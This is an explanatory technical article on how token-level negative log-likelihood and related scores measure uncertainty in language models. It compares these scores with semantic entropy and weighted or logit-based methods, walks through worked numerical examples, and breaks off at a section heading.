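# Token-level negative log-likelihood as a measure of uncertainty in language models, and how it differs from uncertainty about meaning

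## What a language model's probabilities say, and three kinds of uncertainty

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token before it chooses one. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the negative logarithm of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, and it is used as a measure of how uncertain the model is about what it has written. The model already computes these probabilities to write, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Developers use it to decide when a system should decline to answer or when a person should check the reply. Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty NLL measures and how it compares with methods that make the model answer the same question many times.

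### From tokens to the probability of an answer

The pieces are tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, based on the text so far. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

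The software then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and would pick "the" about one time in three. Most systems sample, with a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding, and at 10 the four words are almost equally probable.

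The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and this repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on all the text before it. In the toy example, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

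### Negative log-likelihood and entropy

Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle comfortably. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes the result positive:

token NLL = −ln p(token, given all the text before it)

A token with probability 1 scores zero, and the score rises without limit as the probability falls. The score is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the toy example, "all" scores 0.82 nats (1.18 bits) and the following "the" scores 0.26 nats (0.38 bits). They sum to 1.08 nats (1.56 bits), the negative logarithm of 0.34.

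Entropy is the NLL one should expect before the draw. It weights the NLL of each possible token by that token's probability:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

For the four possible next words after "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53 = 1.21 nats, or 1.75 bits. The maximum, 1.39 nats or 2 bits, would occur if all four words were equally likely. Entropy describes the whole distribution, whereas NLL is calculated only for the token that was generated.

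Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, also uses NLL. It adjusts the model's weights to lower the NLL of each next token in a huge amount of text. Those tokens come from human authors, whereas the tokens scored when NLL is used to measure uncertainty come from the model itself.

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text and does little else reliably. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages: training on instructions with suitable responses, training on human preferences between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model that has gone through at least one of these stages is called a post-trained model, and nearly every chatbot is one. The preference stage raises the probability of responses that raters chose and lowers the probability of those they rejected. After that, a token's probability is no longer just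 an estimate of how often it would come next in ordinary text.

### Which words, which answer, and whether it is right

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the question "What is the capital of France?" to show how string probabilities can mislead. In a version of their example, a model has three possible replies: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "Rome" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these replies is 0.94 nats (1.36 bits), not far below the 1.10 nats of three equally likely replies, even though the model names Paris 90% of the time. A measure called semantic entropy adds the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. Here that combines the two Paris replies and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats (0.47 bits).

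The NLL of a single reply has the same problem. "It's Paris" scores 0.92 nats, nearly all of it from the first token, "It", because once the model has written "It", the rest of the reply, including the city's name, follows with a probability close to 1. "Rome" scores 2.30 nats, and the city's name is the whole reply. Someone who saw only the two totals could tell that "Rome" was the less probable string, but not that one total came from phrasing and the other from geography.

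Three questions are in play here, and they call for different information.

- **Which words will the model write?** The token probabilities answer this directly, since they define a distribution over strings.
- **Which answer will it give?** This takes the total probability of all the strings that amount to the same reply, and so some way of deciding which strings those are.
- **Is the answer right?** No distribution inside the model can settle this, because it depends on the world. A badly trained model might write "Rome" with probability 0.99. Its words and its answer would then be all but certain, and it would be wrong.

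The cheap score measures uncertainty about strings. Users care about meanings.

Most older uses of machine learning did not have this problem. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, an image in class 17 is not also in class 29, so the probability of a label is already the probability of an answer. The same holds for a language model that must reply with one letter from a multiple-choice list. In free text, one answer can be worded in too many ways to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens. Anyone who wants the distribution over answers therefore has to estimate it, usually from a sample of replies. Sampling at a low temperature hides alternatives to which the model gives substantial probability. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0.1 to generate the answer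 being evaluated, and a temperature of 1 to draw 20 more for the methods that need samples.

### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty also differs in its cause. Someone predicting the toss of a fair coin can do no better than 50–50, however much they study. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the event itself. Someone who has forgotten whether the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1814 or 1815 may also be at 50–50, but they could find the answer in a history book. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be removed by learning more.

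Both people face an entropy of exactly one bit (about 0.69 nats), but their uncertainty has different remedies. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain that the entropy of any neural network's prediction is high both when the input is ambiguous and when the model lacks knowledge, so entropy alone cannot distinguish the two. The formal methods for distinguishing them compare the predictions of several models, or of many plausible versions of one model.

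The line between chance and missing information can shift, even for a coin toss. An observer with a fast camera and a good grasp of mechanics could predict some tosses, and would therefore count part of the chance as missing information. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on what the model can represent and which facts it is given.

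For language models, Xia and colleagues classify uncertainty from vague or incomplete prompts as aleatoric. An example would be "Who won the election?" with no country or year. They classify uncertainty from unfamiliar concepts and subjects that the training data barely covers as epistemic. They also count uncertainty as aleatoric when it arises because language often allows several valid responses. On that reading, the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is aleatoric uncertainty, although the capital of France is neither random nor ambiguous. Much of the confusion over what NLL measures starts with this use of "aleatoric" for both chance in the subject matter and freedom in the phrasing.

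### Ranking answers and getting the numbers right

An uncertainty score can be good in two ways. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.7 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on the choice of bins.

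A good confidence score should also rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever its exact values. Researchers measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

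A model can have a perfect AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives three right answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.95 and 0.94. In all six pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer has the lower confidence, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.97, and only 60% of the answers are right. If one of the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.975 instead, one of the six pairs would be out of order and the AUROC would drop to 0.83, but the calibration would barely change.

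Conversely, a model that assigned a confidence of 0.6 to all five answers would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its confidences would be useless for telling which answers to trust, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Rescaling confidences while keeping the answers in the same order can improve or worsen calibration, but it does not change the AUROC.

### What people do with the score

Uncertainty estimates are used mainly to decide when a system should abstain, which researchers call selective prediction. In the scheme that Xia and colleagues describe, the system gives an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise replies "I do not know". With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer answers, and fewer of them are wrong if confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones reasonably well. The system can also use the threshold to pass doubtful questions to a person or to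 a stronger, more expensive model.

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, suggests accepting a classification in a critical application only above some level of confidence, such as 90%, and sending a case for human review when the two most probable labels have nearly equal log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* has the model answer true or false to whether the retrieved documents contain enough to answer the question, and uses the probability of that response as a confidence score. Token probabilities suit these tasks because the model picks from a short fixed list, which leaves it little freedom in its wording.

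A rule such as "accept above 90%" treats the model's probability as the chance that an answer is correct, so it needs calibrated probabilities. Applied to the five answers above, it would accept both wrong ones. A threshold of 0.96 would have rejected them, but finding that threshold requires answers already known to be right or wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing a threshold from such answers, using any uncertainty score. The procedure measures the error rate among accepted answers on a set of questions with known answers and adds a margin to account for the set's limited size. It then picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the user's target error rate.

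Two cautions apply to such guarantees. First, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system releases a wrong answer from the error rate among the answers it releases. If a system answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 4 of those 40 wrong, the first rate is 4% and the second is 10%. Someone reading an answer needs to know the second rate. Second, a threshold or calibration fitted on one kind of question may fail on another. Gillis and Trappenberg note that confidence calibrated on familiar data can stay high on unfamiliar data even when the answers are wrong.

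When a reply is longer than a single label, the user must decide how to combine the probabilities of its tokens into one number before choosing a threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes token and sequence likelihoods as informative but sensitive to length and decoding method. *I-CALM* (2026) adds that the result depends on the rule for combining the tokens, and that the model's wording of its answer can distort it.

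## How token probabilities are turned into one uncertainty score

A reply usually has many token NLLs, but a threshold needs a single number. The simplest rules add the token NLLs, average them or take the largest. These rules can rank the same replies differently, and none of them distinguishes a word such as "the" from the name or date that answers the question. Researchers have therefore proposed refinements that account for meaning but can still work from a single reply.

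### Adding, averaging and taking the maximum

For a reply of L tokens, let pᵢ be the probability of token i given all the text before it, and let Hᵢ be the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at that step. The usual scores are:

- sequence NLL = −Σ ln pᵢ
- mean NLL = −(1/L) Σ ln pᵢ
- perplexity = exp(mean NLL)
- highest token NLL = max(−ln pᵢ)
- mean token entropy = (1/L) Σ Hᵢ

The names of these scores vary between papers. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) uses a "maximum probability" score, one minus the product of the token probabilities. This score increases with the sequence NLL, so the two have the same AUROC. The same is true of perplexity and mean NLL, and of the lowest token probability and the highest token NLL. *CoT-UQ* (2025) also lists the plain average of the token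 probabilities. This can rank replies differently from mean NLL, because in a reply of L tokens, one token with a probability near zero can lower the average by at most 1/L but can raise the mean NLL without limit.

Every score in the list except token entropy needs only one number per token, which the model has already computed. Token entropy needs the whole distribution at each step, or at least the probabilities of the most probable tokens. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

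Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model starts its reply with "The" (probability 0.45), "Canberra" (0.40) or "Sydney" (0.15). After "The" it continues with "capital" (0.95), "of" (0.99), "Australia" (0.99) and "is" (0.98), and then "Canberra" (0.65), "Sydney" (0.30) or "Melbourne" (0.05). To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats each word as one token, omits the token that ends the reply, and gives any remaining probability at each middle step to a single alternative.

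| Reply | Sequence NLL | Mean NLL | Perplexity | Highest token NLL | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 2.09 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 0.37 |

Sequence NLL rates the wrong answer, Sydney, as most uncertain, but it also rates the long Canberra reply as more uncertain than the short one, although both give the same answer. Mean NLL rates the correct one-word reply as most uncertain, because four nearly certain words lower the average in the long replies. The highest token NLL rates the Sydney reply as most uncertain and the long Canberra reply as least. Mean token entropy is the same for the two long replies, because they share every next-token distribution and differ only in which city the model drew from the last one.

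Some evidence favors the maximum over the mean. In preliminary experiments, Fadeeva and colleagues found that the largest token entropy in a claim was a noticeably better sign of error than the average. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) found only a small gap across twelve models that take both images and text, with an AUROC on short answers of 0.75 for the maximum and 0.73 for the mean. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists a cruder option, scoring a longer output by its last token alone. That would work for the long replies above, but not for "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

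These scores remain standard baselines. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared sequence NLL, mean NLL and token entropy with an estimator trained on the model's hidden states (its internal activations). The trained estimator detected wrong answers better than all three, but it needs access to the hidden states and training answers labelled right or wrong, while the baselines need no training.

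### Length

No token has a probability above 1, so adding a token can never lower the sequence NLL. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, on average, a string's probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so its NLL grows roughly in proportion to length. At 0.3 nats per token, a 5-token reply scores 1.5 nats and a 50-token reply scores 15, so a threshold on the sum partly limits length.

Dividing by length became common after Malinin and Gales (2020) studied machine translation and speech recognition in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. Their inputs, and so their outputs, varied greatly in length. To compare uncertainty across them, Malinin and Gales replaced each measure with a per-token "rate", a notion from information theory. For entropy, they divided the NLL of each sampled string by its length, then averaged over the samples.

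Kuhn and colleagues interpret dividing by length as assuming that a reply's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They consider this roughly true in some settings and false in others. They give TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers, as a counterexample, because longer replies there may well be more uncertain. Length then carries information about errors, and dividing by it discards some of that information. They also note that the practice had little theoretical justification, despite its empirical success.

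Length-normalised scores are not probabilities, as Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) explain in *MARS*. In the Australian example, taking the L-th root of each reply's probability gives 0.40, 0.80 and 0.71, which add up to 1.91. According to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), dividing by length can also introduce a bias. The five words before the city have an average NLL of 0.18, so a model could lower its mean NLL by adding similarly predictable words without giving the city a higher probability.

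In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that the plain sum, sequence NLL, did better than the length-normalised version on question answering. They tested four chat models on two datasets, averaging scores over five sampled replies per question. The average AUROC was 0.675 for the sum and 0.644 for the length-normalised version, and the sum scored higher in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations.

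However, that comparison may favour the sum. Duan and colleagues counted a reply as correct if its Rouge-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, was above 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would count as wrong, because only one of its six words matches, which gives a score of 0.29 on the usual F-score version of Rouge-L. When long replies are marked wrong in this way, an uncertainty score that rises with length, such as the sum, can seem better at detecting errors than it is.

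Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that a bias shared by the uncertainty score and the correctness measure distorts AUROC rankings. They confirmed this with seven correctness measures, four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty scores. Judging correctness with a language model gave the least length bias. Results that measure correctness by word overlap are therefore weak evidence about whether to divide an uncertainty score by length.

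### Which string, and at what temperature

An NLL is calculated for one string, so if the software samples its replies, the score can change from run to run. The model in the example might write the long Canberra reply once and the Sydney reply the next time. The average sequence NLL over many sampled replies estimates the sequence entropy, which describes the whole distribution of replies.

Malinin and Gales give two ways to make that estimate. The first averages the NLLs of the sampled strings, using only the probabilities of the tokens that were drawn. The second adds up the entropy of the full next-token distribution at each step along those strings. Both approach the same value as the number of samples grows, but with few samples the second usually depends less on which strings were drawn.

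The NLL of a greedy reply, called G-NLL, is a repeatable score (justified in the next section). Because the greedy reply is not a random draw, its NLL is not an unbiased estimate of sequence entropy. The greedy reply is also not always the most probable one. In the example, greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces the long Canberra reply, which has a probability of 0.27, while the one-word reply "Canberra" has a probability of 0.40.

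The NLL of a human-written answer measures how well the model predicts that person's text. It can be high just because the model would have phrased the same answer differently. Scoring one model's text with another model causes a similar problem. Some earlier work scored biographies written by GPT-3 this way, and Fadeeva and colleagues argue that this biases the evaluation, because the text may differ greatly from what the scoring model would have written.

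The score also depends on the temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 cuts the NLL of "all" after "So long and thanks for" from 0.82 nats to 0.05, although the model itself is unchanged. Seifi and colleagues found that a low temperature can make a score much less useful. Their models wrote answers at a temperature of 0.1, and the highest token entropy from that run had an AUROC of 0.62 on short answers. Running the model again at a temperature of 1, only to measure uncertainty, gave the 0.75 mentioned above but took about twice the computation.

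Someone with the stored logits could recompute the probabilities of the same string at a temperature of 1 instead of doing a second run. But a run at the higher temperature may produce a different string, and every distribution after the first differing token then changes. Seifi and colleagues treat that divergence as part of the signal.

### Weighting the words that carry the answer

In the answer "The capital of France is Paris", only "Paris" answers the question, and the other tokens mostly repeat the question. Duan and colleagues took answers that the open model OPT-13b gave to questions about short passages, deleted the tokens one at a time, and measured how much the meaning changed. Most tokens made little difference, but together they accounted for more of the sequence NLL than the relevant tokens did.

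Their remedy, TokenSAR, uses the deletion test to weight the token NLLs. It takes the question, the reply and the token NLLs, together with a separate model that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1:

relevance Rᵢ = 1 − similarity(question and reply, the same text without token i)

TokenSAR = Σ (Rᵢ / Σⱼ Rⱼ) × (−ln pᵢ)

The weights sum to 1, so the result is a weighted mean NLL and no longer grows automatically with length. If the city name had a weight of 0.9 and each of the other five words 0.02, the long Canberra reply would score 0.41 and the Sydney reply 1.10.

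In the same tests with five sampled replies, TokenSAR averaged 0.678, clearly above the length-normalised score at 0.644 but only 0.003 above the plain sum. The deletion test also has a weakness with names, since removing "William" from "William Shakespeare" changes little because "Shakespeare" still identifies him.

Bakman and colleagues therefore judge whole phrases. Their score, MARS, raises each token's probability to a power and multiplies the results:

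MARS = Π pᵢ^wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(2L) + uᵢ/2

Here uᵢ is the token's importance, and the importances in a reply sum to 1. To set them, the researchers masked each phrase in turn and asked an answer-checking model whether the reply still matched the original. They then trained a small 110-million-parameter model to produce the phrases and their importances in one pass. The negative logarithm of MARS is again a weighted mean NLL, with half the weight spread evenly across tokens and half distributed by importance. If the city has all the importance in a six-word reply, its weight rises from 0.17 to 0.58.

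MARS raised the AUROC of a single reply's length-normalised score by an average of 0.028 across five models and three sets of questions. The gain varied widely. With Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.75, but with the chat version of that model on another dataset, it rose only from 0.641 to 0.645. On 415 medical questions, it rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical questions need longer explanations, so correctness depends on several sentences rather than one phrase.

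One of their tests also helps explain why taking the maximum can work. A model may split "Shakespeare" into "Shake" and "speare", and once it has written the first part, the second is almost certain. Giving all of a phrase's weight to its least certain token worked about as well as sharing it equally (both had an AUROC of 0.751 for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA). Giving it all to the most certain token lowered the AUROC to 0.699, slightly below the score without MARS.

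In models that answer questions about images, the weights can also depend on the image. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities change more when the image is removed, and combines this with the model's attention to the image.

Weighting does not help with the one-word reply "Canberra". Its only token has a weight of 1, so its score stays at 0.92, more than twice that of the long Canberra reply. The token's probability was 0.40, mainly because the model might have opened with "The" instead. The choice of wording and the choice of city occur at the same token, so no weight can separate them.

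### Comparing the alternatives at each step

Fadeeva and colleagues' score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is meant to isolate uncertainty about whether a claim is true from uncertainty about what to mention first or how to word it. It uses the words the model could have written instead, and it applies to individual claims in longer texts such as biographies. When a model writes about someone's education, its probability may be split between mentioning the subject first and mentioning the year of graduation first, or between "painting" and "art". Neither split makes the text less factual, but a split between "painting" and "sculpture" suggests a possible error.

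The method takes the ten most probable alternatives for each word and puts each one in place of the word that the model wrote. A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares the two versions. Such a model decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Alternatives that entail the original count as the same meaning, those that contradict it count as rival facts, and neutral ones drop out:

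CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)]

uncertainty of a claim = 1 − Π CCP(word)

Function words such as "the" and "of" automatically get a CCP of 1. In the Australian example, suppose the NLI model labels "Sydney" as contradicting "Canberra", but labels "The" as neutral. The one-word reply then has a CCP of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 0.73, and an uncertainty of 0.27. If only the city affects the scores of the long replies, their uncertainties are 0.35 for Canberra and 0.70 for Sydney. The two correct replies now have similar scores, and the wrong one has a much higher score.

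Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people, which they split into claims and checked automatically against Wikipedia. CCP reached an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.59 for sequence probability and 0.58 for perplexity. The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo were lower and closer together, at 0.58, 0.54 and 0.53 respectively. On 100 claims from Vicuna 13B that people had checked by hand, CCP reached 0.78 and sequence probability 0.67. Part of the benefit came from ignoring function words, which added 0.03 to the AUROC.

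The method depends on the NLI model and on how much text that model receives. Giving it the whole preceding sentence, rather than just the claim so far, lowered the AUROC by more than 0.07. The claims must also be extracted from the text first, which the researchers did with GPT-4.

Estimates of how much time natural language inference (NLI) scoring adds differ widely. Fadeeva and colleagues measured 8% more running time than with sequence probability, or 3% more with a smaller NLI model, excluding the time needed to split the text into claims. Dentan and colleagues report that NLI-based scoring can take longer than generating the reply. Hardware and batching probably explain part of the difference, since Fadeeva and colleagues processed each biography as a single batch on two GPUs.

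Dentan and colleagues replace the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Two tokens that often have the same neighbours, as "699" and "499" do in prices, are treated as interchangeable and probably state conflicting facts. The score is high only when the probability is spread over several tokens and those tokens conflict. Across 16 models and four languages, CCP was slightly better overall, but the new method ran at least 8.2 times as fast. The new method was also better among the claims it flagged most strongly: at thresholds that caught up to a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP.

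Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, need no second model either. Before any questions arrive, they group the vocabulary by the similarity of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. At each step they add up the probabilities of all tokens in the same group as the chosen one, such as "TV" and "television". They also include tokens that match the start of the text that follows, such as "tele". The score is

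uncertainty = 1 − Π (total probability of the chosen token's group)

In tests with six open models on three question sets, this score had an AUROC between 0.01 and 0.06 higher than the plain probability of the reply. The largest gain was from 0.770 to 0.827, for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The extra running time was on average 98% lower than for CCP. But a product over all tokens still tends to penalise long replies, and the groups don't depend on context, so a word with two meanings can end up in the wrong group.

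These two fast methods are in tension, because Cao and colleagues take similarity between tokens as a sign of shared meaning, whereas Dentan and colleagues take shared neighbours as a sign of conflict. Synonyms and rival answers can both appear in similar contexts. Dentan and colleagues tested their measure on 100 pairs each of synonyms, of broader and narrower terms, and of other related words. The first two groups came out as markedly less contradictory than the third, so the measure does separate them to some extent.

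### Evidence that probabilities discard

Every score so far starts from normalised probabilities. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that normalisation removes useful information. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most probable first token of a name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. A model that had learned none might spread its probability just as widely. Softmax preserves the differences between logits but discards their overall level, which Ma and colleagues interpret as the amount of evidence the model gathered in training.

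Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at each step, α₁ to α_K, and treats them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It computes two quantities:

AU = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

Here α₀ is the sum of the αs and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. AU is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty and is high when the evidence is spread evenly. EU is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty and is high when there is little total evidence. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), and a reply's reliability is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

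On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU had the highest AUROC for all six Llama models tested. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, its AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.643 for token entropy and 0.614 for token probability. Across the six models, it beat the best alternative by 0.024 to 0.075.

The theory behind it is less secure than these results. Ma and colleagues note that the logits 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), yet EU is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. They reply that training fixes the level of the logits, and they split the training loss into two parts, one of which penalises shifts in that level. But the whole loss does not change when every logit rises by the same amount, so the other part must cancel that penalty exactly. The loss alone therefore does not guarantee that the level of the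 logits reflects the model's knowledge, though something else in training may still tie the two together.

### What the model's provider has to return

Anyone running an open model can read all of these numbers directly. With a commercial model, users can choose only scores that they can compute from what the provider's API returns.

| Score | What it needs from the model | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
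| Sequence, mean and highest token NLL | Log-probability of each chosen token | None |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of all tokens, or of the most probable ones | None |
| TokenSAR | Log-probability of each chosen token | One similarity comparison per token |
| MARS | Log-probability of each chosen token | One pass of a small model |
| CCP | About ten alternatives per word | NLI comparisons and splitting into claims |
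| Semantic Token Clustering | Probabilities of all tokens, and their embeddings | Grouping the vocabulary once |
| LogTokU | The largest logits at each step | None |

The OpenAI and Google developer guides discussed earlier both use token log-probabilities, which are enough for the NLL scores, TokenSAR and MARS. Token-level scores can therefore be used with closed models whose interfaces return these values, although Seifi and colleagues rule them out for all closed models.

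CCP also needs the alternatives, but OpenAI's interface returned at most five per token when Fadeeva and colleagues ran their tests. In their experiments, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered the AUROC by 0.02, and they suggest that the limit partly explains the weaker results for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Log-probabilities cannot replace logits for LogTokU. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a constant shared by every token at that step, and subtracting that constant removes the overall level of the logits, which LogTokU is meant to measure. Cao and colleagues note that closed models typically expose neither logits nor embeddings, so their method, like LogTokU, is mainly useful to people who run open models.

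## Why the score is read as aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers often label a model's NLL or entropy "aleatoric", which would make it a measure of chance or ambiguity rather than of gaps in the model's knowledge. They do this because the usual decomposition of uncertainty counts entropy within a model as aleatoric and disagreement between models as epistemic. The label extends to NLL because the average NLL of a model's own replies equals the entropy of its distribution over replies. Most people have only one model, so they can report its entropy but can't measure disagreement between models.

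### From one reply to entropy

If a model gives reply y the probability p(y), the average NLL of replies sampled from it is

expected NLL = Σ p(y) × (−ln p(y)) = sequence entropy

In the earlier example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Rome" have NLLs of 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30 nats, and their probability-weighted average is the entropy, 0.94 nats. The NLL of one sampled reply is therefore an unbiased but noisy estimate of the entropy. Its standard deviation in this example is 0.47 nats, half the entropy, and averaging over ten sampled replies would reduce that to 0.15.

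The equality holds only if the software samples replies from the same distribution it uses to score them. Replies sampled at temperature 0.5 and scored at temperature 1 will usually have too low an average NLL, because the lower temperature favours probable strings.

Some of the noise is useful for catching errors. The entropy is 0.94 nats whichever reply the user sees, but the NLL is 2.30 nats if that reply is "Rome".

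### Entropy within models and disagreement between them

The standard decomposition starts from a set of models that all fit the training data, each weighted by its plausibility. Averaging their predictions gives one combined distribution, whose entropy is the total uncertainty. As Gillis and Trappenberg set it out, this total splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information

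The models' average entropy, also called expected entropy, is the part labelled aleatoric. Mutual information is the part labelled epistemic. It measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which model is right, and it is zero when all the models agree.

Suppose two models are equally plausible and a question has two possible answers. The models' average prediction is 50–50 in every row of this table, so the total uncertainty is always 0.69 nats, but the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differs.

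| Predictions of the two models | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1/0 and 0/1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

(The parts in the 0.9/0.1 row add up to 0.69 before rounding.)

Someone who has only the 0.9/0.1 model can calculate its entropy, 0.33 nats. The 0.37 nats of disagreement still exist, but measuring them requires comparing the two models. Any uncertainty calculated from one model alone counts as expected entropy, and so is labeled "aleatoric".

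Researchers can get more than one prediction by training several models or perturbing one model many times, but both methods take a lot of compute for large language models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) concludes that mutual information has no tractable estimator at that scale, and uses an approximation based on variances instead.

Adding more models would not make the aleatoric label reliable either. If two models both split their probability evenly between Canberra and Sydney, their mutual information is zero and the decomposition counts all 0.69 nats as aleatoric, although Australia's capital is a settled fact. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make the general point that expected entropy includes every error the models share, such as errors that arise because all of them are too small. They compared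 models of many sizes and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. The error that disagreement misses fell faster, by about 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the error as models grow, but not all of it.

The 0.6/0.4 row shows another weakness, which Gillis and Trappenberg report from work by Wimmer and colleagues. The two models favour different answers, but 97% of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric because neither model is confident.

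There is also a version of the decomposition for someone who has one particular model and wants to know how far to trust it. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, write the total as the average cross-entropy between the given model, w, and the other plausible models, v:

average cross-entropy(w, v) = entropy(w) + average KL(w, v)

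Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra NLL from scoring w's replies with v's probabilities instead of w's own. Researchers can compute the entropy term from the given model alone, but computing the KL term requires all the plausible alternatives, so in practice they drop it.

For the 0.9/0.1 model in the table, the entropy is still 0.33 nats, but the epistemic part is now 0.88 nats instead of 0.37. The two versions differ only in the epistemic part, which a single model's entropy leaves out. The derivation also works if meaning classes replace strings. Semantic entropy is then labelled aleatoric too, because the label comes from using a single model, whether its probabilities are for strings or for meanings.

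### How the choice of scoring rule leads to G-NLL

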